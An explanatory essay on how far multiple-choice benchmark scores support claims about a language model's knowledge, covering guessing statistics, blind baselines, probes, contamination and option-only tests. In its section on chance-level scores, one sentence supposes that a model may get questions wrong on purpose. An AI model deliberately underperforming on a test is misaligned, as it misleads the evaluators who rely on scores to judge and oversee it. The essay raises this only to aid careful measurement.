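# What above-chance accuracy can and cannot tell us about a model's internal knowledge

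## From a test score to a claim about what a model knows

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To find out what a model can do, researchers usually give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers, and count how many it gets right. Many benchmarks offer four options per question, so random guessing would get 25% right on average. This is called the chance level. When a model scores above chance, people often say that it knows the subject, reasons about it, or represents it internally.

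Suppose a model scores 31% on a four-option biology test, and someone says that it "knows some biology". The claim sounds modest, but it can take in as many as four steps:

1. The score is not luck.
2. The score does not come from shortcuts, meaning cues that yield the right answer without the knowledge or reasoning that the question-writer wanted to test.
3. The right answers come from the knowledge or reasoning that the claim names, in this case knowledge of biology.
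4. A particular internal representation, of how cells release energy for instance, produced those answers.

Each step needs its own evidence. Statistics can test whether a score is due to luck, and the result depends heavily on the number of questions. But if the right answer is C 31% of the time, a program that always answers C also scores 31%, and a longer test with the same imbalance will give the same result. Detecting this requires comparing the model with the blind baseline, the best accuracy possible without the information the test should require. Even a model that beats this baseline may have seen the questions during training (contamination), and ruling that out takes altered questions, new questions or control over the training text. No test that looks only at answers can establish the fourth step, which is needed for any claim about a model's internal knowledge, though not for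 every claim that a model "knows" something.

The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the general point as a formula, M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. Even generalizing from the test to similar questions requires assumptions. It is enough to assume that the test questions are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous. None of these conditions is about biology. When they all hold, we can estimate the model's error rate on similar questions, but we can't conclude from them where its right answers came from.

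### How a question becomes an answer

A language model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates the lists by mixing in information from other tokens. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, also called internal or hidden states. The activations for one token at one layer form a vector, usually written **h**, with thousands of entries. A single entry need not correspond to anything a person could name.

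From the last layer's activations the model computes a score for every token that might come next. This score is the token's logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a model gives the letters A, B, C and D logits of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and 0 on a biology question. Among these four letters, the probabilities are then about 49%, 33%, 11% and 7%. The margin is the difference between two logits, here 0.4 between A and B. If the software always takes the most likely token, the model emits A. Accuracy depends only on the emitted letter, so if the right answer is B, this counts as an error even though the model gave B three times the probability of C.

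The model can also write before it answers. It emits a token, the software adds that token to the input, and the whole computation runs again. Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out in this way before its answer, and latent reasoning is reasoning that it carries out in its activations without writing it down. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass has a fixed number of layers, so it is poorly suited to a computation whose number of steps grows with the problem, whereas each written token adds another pass. A short, fixed sequence of steps may still fit inside one pass.

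Researchers find out what the activations contain by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations **h**, s = **w**·**h** + b. A researcher runs the model on a few thousand true and false statements, records **h** for each, and adjusts the weights **w** and the constant b until s is usually high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that weren't used to set **w** and b.

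Researchers often measure a probe's performance by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two true statements get scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A probe with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false" or on how many of the statements are true.

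### Four senses of "the model knows X"

With these pieces in hand, it is possible to say more exactly what someone might mean by "the model knows X":

- Answering: the model gives the right answer across different wordings of the question.
- Ranking: the model gives the right answer a higher score than the wrong ones.
- Decodability: a probe can recover X from the model's activations.
- Use: the model's computation relies on X in producing its answer.

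The condition about wordings is hard to meet. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reports that changes as slight as extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of examples can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A model's correct answer to one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that it will answer another correctly.

Two people who disagree over whether a model knows something may both be right, because for any two of the four senses, a model can know it in one and not the other. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe experiments that show this for answering and ranking. Hu and Frank tested models' grasp of grammar in two ways. They asked a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and they also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two.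 Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so a model can rank the grammatical sentence higher and still pick the wrong one when asked.

A network can compute the right answer internally and still often give a wrong one. This happens in small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Such a network first memorises the sums in its training data and later forms a general mechanism for adding. Nanda and colleagues, whose work Millière and Rathkopf also discuss, found that the memorised sums can still interfere after the mechanism has formed, keeping accuracy on new sums down until a later phase of training removes them.

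The gap between decodability and use is more a matter of principle. *Representation in large language models* (2025) spells out what it takes for an internal state R to carry information about some feature z. Their mutual information has to be greater than zero:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R) > 0

H(z) is the average surprise at learning the value of z, and H(z | R) is the average surprise that remains once R is known. A probe that beats 0.5 on fresh examples is evidence that H(z | R) is lower than H(z), which means that R carries information about z. This condition is easy to meet because almost everything correlates with something else. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works, but nobody uses that information to find their way. On this account, for R to represent z, it must also play a causal role in behaviour related to z. We can test this by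 altering R and checking whether the behaviour changes as R's supposed content would predict.

Hypothetical examples show how the other three pairs can differ. For ranking and use, a model may rank "mitochondrion" above three other cell parts only because it is the most common of the four words in the training text, without using any information about what mitochondria do. For ranking and decodability, suppose the training text keeps repeating the myth that bats are blind. The model's final scores could favour the myth while a middle layer still marks it as a myth, and a probe on that layer would detect this. For answering and decodability, suppose developers trained a model to decline every question about viruses. It would give no right answers, however the questions were worded, but a probe might still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model can also answer correctly when a probe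 finds nothing, because the probe may be too simple for the way the network encodes the information.

### Retrieval, reasoning and Block's machine

People often use "knows" to include "can work out", but the two claims need different evidence. A model retrieves an answer when it recalls a stored association between the question and the answer. It reasons when it combines separately stored or given pieces of information through intermediate results. A model that has seen the sentence "Yoko Ono is the spouse of the performer of Imagine" can retrieve the answer to the matching question. A model that has seen only the separate facts that John Lennon performed the song and that Ono married Lennon has to combine them to answer. Nwadike and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system reasons only if it chooses its next step and decides when to stop based on what it has found so far.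 They also distinguish exact memorisation, which fails when the wording changes, from learned association, which survives a paraphrase. Consistent answers across wordings are therefore evidence against exact memorisation, but not against retrieval in general.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no set of answers, however good, could in principle prove that the system giving them is intelligent. Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. They load the list into a simple machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types out the second line. After each new sentence from the judge, the machine narrows the list to the conversations that still match and replies in the same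 way. Every reply is sensible, but the machine, in Block's phrase, "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on how the system produces it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, counts against its intelligence. Even if that is right for open conversation, it does not help with a multiple-choice test, because a table listing the right letter for every question scores 100% and produces the same answer sheet as a biologist who answers every question correctly.

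The obvious objection to Block's argument is that his machine would be too large to exist. He estimated that there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a fair reply for a question about meaning, but someone interpreting a test result wants to know how an actual system got its answers, so what can physically exist matters a great deal.

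The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, made the point with addition. A person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums. The person could look up each sum in a book with an entry for every possible list, but that book would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. Even a book with 10^20 entries would include a randomly drawn list with a probability of only 10^−180. A pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table for adding single digits and a few rules for carrying, however, is enough for every list. Levesque holds that a person who follows the pamphlet really is adding.

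Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, did a similar calculation for conversation. Speech carries roughly 17 bits of information per second, so the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and a machine with N bits of storage can cover only about log₂(N)/17 seconds. Doubling the storage adds about 0.06 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre can cover less than six seconds. At the limit of one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics recognises, storage can cover about 27 seconds.

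If a system with finite memory keeps answering correctly as a tester draws new questions from a vast space, pure lookup is not a plausible explanation. This argument is strong for arithmetic but much weaker for the biology test, which has only a few hundred textbook questions, all of which may have been in the training text. The argument also doesn't rule out a mixture of stored answers and rules of thumb, which Block had already suggested as a more efficient way to build such a machine. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys the behavioural and internal evidence and concludes, with some qualifications, that language models are more than approximate lookup tables. That conclusion is about what models can do, so a model may still have retrieved a particular answer from memory.

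Retrieval is not always a defect. A person who knows which organelle makes most of a cell's ATP has probably just remembered it, and we still count that as knowledge. Retrieval casts far more doubt on the claim that a model reasons about biology than on the claim that it knows some biology. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly observes that memorisation is compatible with representation, as long as representing something means only carrying information about it.

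### Competence, performance and construct validity

A score can also understate what a model knows. Cognitive scientists explain this using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and performance as what the system does when prompted to show that knowledge. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. A test that avoids such a limitation can also confirm a failure. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees merely lacked the vocal tract for English taught one sign language instead, but it never acquired the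 syntax.

Firestone was writing mainly about image classifiers. Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models, and they define competence without mentioning knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They complain that people who study these models use the distinction only to explain away successes. Their best example of using it to explain a failure involves sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Humans had outperformed language models on these sentences, but only the humans had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

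This line of defence is risky because one can blame almost any failure on some side issue. When GPT models did well on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) but badly on the same puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell took the drop to mean that the models lacked a general ability for analogy. Webb and colleagues blamed the counting that a shuffled alphabet requires. Researchers can decide between these readings as they did with the babies and the chimpanzee, by removing the suspected obstacle, for instance by letting the model count with a program, and seeing whether the failure goes away.

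Psychologists call the broader problem one of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as "the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence" for claims about what one set out to measure. For the paper, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most had therefore not dealt properly with luck, as in the biology example, let alone with where the right answers came from.

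*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes getting better evidence from nomological networks, an idea Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955. A nomological network is a set of predicted relations between a capability, the narrower tasks that make it up and other capabilities. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the network from a standard theory of human abilities. A reasoning score should combine several tasks, such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. Across many models, it should rise and fall with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. If the predictions fail, either the tests or the theory must change, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

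The same approach makes it possible to check the claim that a model "knows some biology". If the claim is true, the model should also beat the blind baseline on a second biology test by different authors, and its score should hold up when the questions are reworded. Further training on biology textbooks should also raise its score more than further training on case law. A single score of 31% tests none of these predictions. Lin adds that more ambitious claims need more evidence, so describing a model's behaviour takes less evidence than identifying the process that produces it.

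The main objection comes from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who argues that correlations are never enough and that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too much to ask of language models at present, because research on their internals has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition, and nothing as broad as reasoning. That position seems reasonable for comparing models or predicting how they will do on related tasks. It doesn't support the claim that a particular internal representation produced the answers, because that claim is causal and could be false even if models satisfied every correlation in the network.

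## What the statistics of guessing allow one to infer

Suppose that the biology test has 500 questions with four options each, and that the model gets 155 of them right, which is 31%. What we can infer from a score of 31% depends on the number of questions and on what a responder with no knowledge would score. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026), for example, reports that a LLaMA model answered 31.01% of multiple-choice exam questions correctly, which was not significantly better than random guessing.

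### Testing for luck

A model that picks uniformly at random among four options has a probability of g = 1/4 of getting each question right, regardless of how it did on the others. Its number of right answers on n = 500 questions follows a binomial distribution:

mean = ng = 125

standard deviation = √(ng(1 − g)) = √93.75 ≈ 9.7

The model's score of 155 is 30 above the mean, or z = 30/9.7 ≈ 3.1 standard deviations. A uniform guesser would get 155 or more right about once in 700 tests, so by the usual standards we would reject the hypothesis that the model was guessing uniformly.

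This means only that 155 right answers would be very unusual for a uniform guesser. To work out the chance that the model was guessing, which is not one in 700, we would also need to know how plausible guessing was before the test and how well other explanations predict the score. The result is also not stronger evidence for knowledge than for any other process that gets slightly more than a quarter of the questions right.

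On 100 four-option questions, a uniform guesser's score has a standard deviation of 4.3, so 31 right answers give a z of only 1.4. A uniform guesser does at least that well about one time in ten.

The chance level also changes if questions have different numbers of options. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) calculates it by averaging one over the number of options across all questions. If half the biology questions had two options and half had four, the chance level would be 37.5%, and a score of 31% would be below chance.

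### How many answers does the model know?

The simplest way to turn a score into an amount of knowledge is to assume that knowledge is all or nothing. The model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses uniformly on the rest, so its expected accuracy is

p = k + (1 − k)g

Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (p − g)/(1 − g) = (0.31 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.08

So the model knows about 40 of the 500 answers. It guesses on the other 460 and gets a quarter of them, 115, right by luck. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo et al., 2026) uses this kind of correction for questions about film and other arts that have four to eight options, so a uniform guesser's expected score is zero regardless of the number of options.

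Bayes' rule tells us how much a single right answer shows under the same assumption:

P(knows | right) = k/(k + (1 − k)g) = 0.08/0.31 ≈ 26%

A right answer picked as an example of what the model knows will be a lucky guess about three times in four, even though the test as a whole gives good evidence against uniform guessing.

Asking the same question repeatedly makes it much easier to distinguish knowledge from guessing. If a model that doesn't know the answer guesses independently each time, the probability that it knows the answer is 58% after two correct responses out of two, 85% after three out of three, and 99% after five out of five.

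### Knowing an answer or ruling one out

Knowledge is often partial. Suppose the model doesn't fully know any of the answers, but on 72% of the questions it can rule out one option. On those 360 questions it guesses among the remaining three options and gets 120 right. On the other 140 it guesses among all four and gets 35 right, for the same total of 155.

If the model knows a fraction k of the answers and can rule out exactly one option on a further fraction e, its expected accuracy is

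p = 1/4 + 3k/4 + e/12

Every combination of k and e with 9k + e = 0.72 gives 31% accuracy. For example, the model could know the answers to 4% of the questions and rule out one option on another 36%. More questions of the same kind would give a better estimate of p, but would not distinguish k from e.

Other measurements can distinguish the two extreme cases. The table gives the expected results for each, assuming that the model makes a fresh guess every time it has to guess.

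| Measurement | Knows 8%, guesses on the rest | Rules out one option on 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one attempt | 31% | 31% |
| Right on both of two attempts | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Right on all of five attempts | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Right when choosing between the right option and one wrong option | 54% | 62% |
| Share of wrong options it can strike out | 8% | 24% |

Repeated attempts are the easiest of these to arrange, but the guesses may not be independent. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model will give the same guess every time. The tester can shuffle the options between attempts so that a preference for a particular letter doesn't always favor the same option.

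In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) made 26 variations of each of 1,273 five-option medical questions by reordering the options, pairing the right answer with one wrong answer, or adding "none of the above". GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when it had to answer every variation correctly. A smaller medical model had a similar ordinary score, but its consistency-adjusted score was less than half its original score.

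A model that always picks the longest option will be right every time on questions where the right option is the longest, whatever order the options appear in. Cavalin and colleagues therefore go too far in taking full consistency as a sign of real knowledge. Inconsistency doesn't prove guessing either, since the option "none of the above" can confuse a model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

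A model's confidence could also separate the two cases. The rheumatology study kept only the answers to which a model assigned a probability of at least 0.90 and measured how many were right. If confidence tracked knowledge perfectly, this rule would keep about 40 answers from the model that knows 8%, all right, and none from the model that only rules options out.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several scoring rules from education on 31 models. One of them, negative marking, gives a point for a right answer and takes away 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong one, where n is the number of options. On the biology test this yields 155 − 345/3 = 40 points in both cases, because negative marking is the correction for guessing in another form. Elimination scoring, where the model lists the options it thinks are wrong, does separate the two cases. But the study also found that models differ in how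 readily they commit. GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while LLaMA-3.1 models hesitated to eliminate options. A low elimination score may therefore reflect caution as well as ignorance.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests for partial knowledge in another way. It pools all the options from several questions on the same topic into one list and asks the model to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it, while a model that relied on discarding the weak options of a single question now has many more to discard.

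On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, two models that scored about 31% with four options got different results when the list grew to twenty. Gemma 3 12B went from 31.1% to 29.9%, a change small enough that Eltahir and colleagues decline to interpret it, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 31.6% to 23.4%. They call the lost accuracy "elimination credit", but it can include luck, since a uniform guesser, who eliminates nothing, would fall from 25% to 5%.

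It also matters which questions the model gets right. If it knows forty answers, they might all be about genetics, and it would perform at chance on everything else. A weak ability to rule out one option might instead raise the score slightly on every topic. Neither pattern is certain, but breaking the score down by topic is easy and could reveal whether the correct answers are concentrated in one area.

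### When 31% is the blind baseline

The chance level is 25% if the model guesses uniformly. It is also 25% if the test-maker placed the right answers at random, because then favoring some letters over others does not raise the average score above 25%.

If C is the right answer to 155 of the 500 questions, always answering C scores 31%. The blind baseline is then at least 31%, and the model's total is not evidence that it knows any biology. The binomial test still correctly rejects uniform guessing, because always answering C is not uniform guessing.

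The obvious way to correct for a blind baseline b is to replace g with b in the calculations above. If b is 28%, the expected score is 140 with a standard deviation of 10, so z falls to 1.5 and the estimate of k falls from 8% to about 4%.

A baseline of 31% shows that the imbalance could explain the score, but not that it does. For that, the tester needs to look at the model's answers. If it answered C every time, the matter is settled. If it chose each letter 125 times, its letter frequencies alone would produce an expected accuracy of

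Σ_j q_j r_j = 25%

where q_j is the share of questions whose right answer is letter j and r_j is the share of the model's answers that are j. In that case 155 is surprising again. The tester can check this directly by shuffling the model's answers among the questions several thousand times and counting how often the shuffled answers score 155 or more. If this rarely happens, something in the individual questions or options must be guiding the model, though it could still be a shortcut.

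Letter frequency is the easiest cue to find, but right options may also be longer than wrong ones or fit the grammar of the question better. Nobody can be sure they have found the best way to answer without the required knowledge, so any measured baseline, such as a model's accuracy with the question hidden, is a lower bound on the true one.

### Open-ended questions

Removing the answer options is one way to eliminate the 25% floor. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends this for testing knowledge. It cites education research in which students answered multiple-choice questions correctly, but their free responses showed gaps in their understanding.

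*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, sets the chance level at 1/2 for yes-or-no answers, 1/N for a choice from N fixed values, and zero for free text and numbers. Zero is reasonable for a random guesser, which will almost never produce a word like "mitochondrion", but it can be far too low as a blind baseline. A question about how often patients should have a check-up, for example, may have only a handful of plausible answers, such as every one, two or five years.

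*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) works out how accurate informed guessing can be when a model must report an exact count. A model that knows only the rough size can do no better than guess the most likely value. If there are 20 equally likely values, it will be right 5% of the time. If one value is right in 31% of cases, it can score 31% by always giving that value. Close answers get no credit, so the baseline stays low as long as there are many plausible values and they are about equally likely.

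The same could happen on an open-ended biology test. Suppose that every question asks for an organelle and the answer is "mitochondrion" 31% of the time. A model that recognises only that the question calls for an organelle can match our 31% score by always answering "mitochondrion". That score reflects knowledge of what sort of answer the question needs, but not the knowledge that the question-writer wanted to test. A tester can estimate this baseline by sorting the questions by type of answer and counting how often the most common answer of each type is right.

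### Small tests, related questions and many tries

People usually want to know how a model would do on other questions of the same kind, and not just whether it beat a guesser on these ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.31 × 0.69/500) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

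and the usual 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96 SE, runs from 26.9% to 35.1%.

This formula relies on a normal approximation that fails on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the interval has zero width, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer et al. recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

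For 155 out of 500, the Wilson interval is 27.1% to 35.2%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. Correcting these limits for guessing gives a k of between 3% and 14%, or between 14 and 68 known answers, which is a much wider range in proportion. The share of right answers that come from knowledge could be anywhere from 10% to 39%.

Questions that share a passage or a template make the score less certain, because a model that gets one of them right is more likely to get the others right. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

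Under the classical formula, this effect multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. Suppose our 500 questions come from 100 textbook passages with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3. The variance is then 2.2 times as large, and the standard error is 3.1 points. The confidence interval widens to 25%–37%, which now includes chance accuracy.

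Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how severe this can be on GSM-Symbolic, a test that produces variants of school mathematics problems by changing details in a template. For one small model, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100, but they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu largely corrected them by using ρ from an earlier set of questions, since ten templates were too few to estimate ρ well.

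The binomial test, by contrast, still works when questions share passages, because a model that makes a fresh random guess on every question gets independent results anyway. So 155 right answers remain strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model is guessing this way. They are weaker evidence against guesses that repeat. Suppose the 500 questions are really 100 questions in five languages, and the model makes one blind guess per question and repeats it in every language. It has then made only 100 guesses, and as we saw, it would score 31% or more one time in ten.

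Asking each question several times reduces the noise from the model's own randomness, but not the uncertainty from having only 500 questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Getting a second answer to each question then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

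Reporting only the best result from many prompts or models is another way to mistake luck for knowledge. If a model guesses at random on a 100-question test under each of 20 prompts, its best score will be about 33% on average. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) therefore recommends comparing the best prompt with the expected best of the same number of random guessers. Our 500-question result is more robust, but if 100 models that know no biology take the test, there is still a 13% chance that at least one gets 155 or more right.

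Comparing many pairs of models raises the same problem. *AusClinBench* compares 378 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about 19 would appear to differ even if all the models were equally good. It therefore applies the Holm correction, which tests the smallest p-value against 5% divided by 378, the next smallest against 5% divided by 377, and so on.

### Guessing in item response theory

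The correction for guessing treats all questions alike. Item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams, gives each question its own curve. In the three-parameter version, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The guessing parameter c is the floor, which *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) defines as the probability of a right answer from someone for whom the question is much too hard. With c = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of being right. The equation has the same form as p = g + (1 − g)k, except that the floor and the amount of knowledge can vary between questions.

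Researchers can set c in advance or estimate it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) fixes it at one over the number of options, which keeps the assumption of uniform guessing. Estimating c avoids this assumption but makes it harder to say what c measures. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as allowing for weak models that answer correctly "for unintended reasons". Those reasons could include a telltale option or a question that many weak models saw in training, neither of which is guessing in the ordinary sense.

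Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, provide some evidence that c reflects more than luck. They fitted the equation to about 100 models on translated versions of two tests. Questions with a high c in one language tended to have a high c in the others, with an agreement of 0.37 to 0.55 on the multiple-choice test, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Uniform guessing among four options would give every question the same floor, leaving no real ranking to agree on. The agreement was 0.41 even on the mathematics test, which has no options to guess from. The estimates of c may be confounded with difficulty, and it would be a mistake to read them as measurements of how often models guess.

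Including a guessing parameter does not always help. Dhar and colleagues used the fitted equations to pick the most informative half of the multiple-choice questions, then checked whether this half ranked the models in the same order as the full test. The rank correlation was 0.85 when the equations included difficulty and discrimination, and 0.76 when they also included guessing.

Item response theory can distinguish between models with nearly the same accuracy. Li and colleagues found two models that scored 71.3% and 71.4% on a science test, but the first ranked 270th in estimated ability and the second 2,612th. The first model's right answers were mostly on harder questions, which could be because it was more able or because it had seen those questions before. The curve fitted to each question describes how models in general respond to it, so we can't use it to determine why a particular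 model answered correctly.

### A score at chance does not show ignorance

Suppose that another model gets exactly 125 of the 500 questions right. It may still know some biology. Even under the all-or-nothing assumption, the 95% interval for its accuracy reaches 29%, which would correspond to knowing about 5% of the answers, or some 26 questions. A model that scored 25% on a 100-question test could know a much larger share.

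Misconceptions can also offset knowledge in the score. The model might know the answers to 50 questions, get 150 wrong because of firm misconceptions, and guess on the remaining 300. It would get 50 + 75 = 125 right. The correction for guessing gives k = 0 because it assumes the model has no misconceptions. Repeated attempts with shuffled options would reveal the 50 questions the model always gets right and the 150 it always gets wrong.

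The way a model gives its answers can also hide what it knows. Suppose it is so biased toward the letter A that it answers A to every question, on a test where each of the four letters is right equally often. It scores 25%, but if we subtracted the same amount from the logit for A on every question, the right option might usually have the highest logit. A model that scores at chance, such as 125 out of 500, may also have information about the right answers in its activations that never reaches its output, or it may be getting questions wrong on purpose.

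## Tests that remove the question, alter it, or ask another model

### Showing only the options

Counting how often each letter is the right answer reveals only the simplest way to beat 25% on the biology test without knowing the questions. A tester can look for subtler ways by removing the 500 questions, showing the model only the answer options, and counting how many it still gets right. Suppose the model that got 155 right with the questions gets 150 right without them. Seeing the questions then added only five right answers overall, so its 31% score is very poor evidence that it understands them.

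Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran this test in *Artifacts or Abduction* on four open models, the largest being LLaMA-2 70B. They used three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, from history to logic) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text). In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer. LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

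To find the reason, they first tested whether the models had memorised the answer key. They restored the questions and replaced the options with blanks or with four copies of the right answer, so that only a model that had memorised the letter could do well. The models beat the baseline just once, and barely. Next they showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. On ARC and MMLU the models were less accurate this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably comparing the options with each other. Finally, they asked LLaMA-2 to write the missing question and then answer it. In a sample from ARC, LLaMA-2 picked the right option and wrote a question that one of the options answered in 43 cases. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original, though the wording was never identical.

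More recent models extract much more information from the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models without the questions, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages from RACE, a reading test, but kept the questions and options. Gemini 3.8 Flash still got 67.4% right, compared with 96.3% with the passages. Some of that could be memory, since an earlier critique of multiple-choice tests by Balepur and colleagues cites an estimate that GPT-3 had already seen 45% of RACE's test questions.

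*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how hard it is to repair a test that has this problem. The test is Ukraine's official exam for appeal-court judge candidates, which has 11,990 four-option questions. Ovcharov had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answer each one eight times with the question hidden and the options in random order. Haiku was right 38.3% of the time. It got all eight attempts right on 1,419 questions, while a guesser would do so on fewer than one on average.

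Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, which is below chance because the filter had removed the questions it usually got right. But with the question still hidden, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

Favoring one letter can inflate such scores. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2% on the same questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was right 29% of the time. Its letter frequencies alone predict a score of 28.7%, by the formula Σ_j q_j r_j from the previous section. GPT-5.6's letter frequencies predict 25.0%, and its actual score was 26.5 points higher. Only four of the 18 models that Ovcharov checked in this way scored far above their predicted scores, and the rest were within 3.1 points of theirs.

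Ovcharov also cancelled out the effect of position by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy for each position equals the share of its picks that go there, so the four accuracies add up to 1, an average of 25%. On a sample of 400 questions, GPT-5.6's four accuracies added up to 2.01, an average of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored the last option, picking it 45% of the time, but its accuracies still added up to 1.43, so it was also using the content of the options.

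The exam and its answers have been public since July 2024, so the models may have memorized them. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question and asked the models to reproduce it. The examiner made up the wording of the wrong options, so a model can't work it out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, which suggests that its training data included some of the exam. When answering blind, it was no more accurate on those questions than on the others, although the data would still fit an advantage of up to 14 points.

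Prompting a model with only the options measures what that model extracts from them, which may be less than they contain. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. Before the training it had scored 23%, so a blind baseline from prompting alone would have been 18 points too low.

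### Cheating or inference

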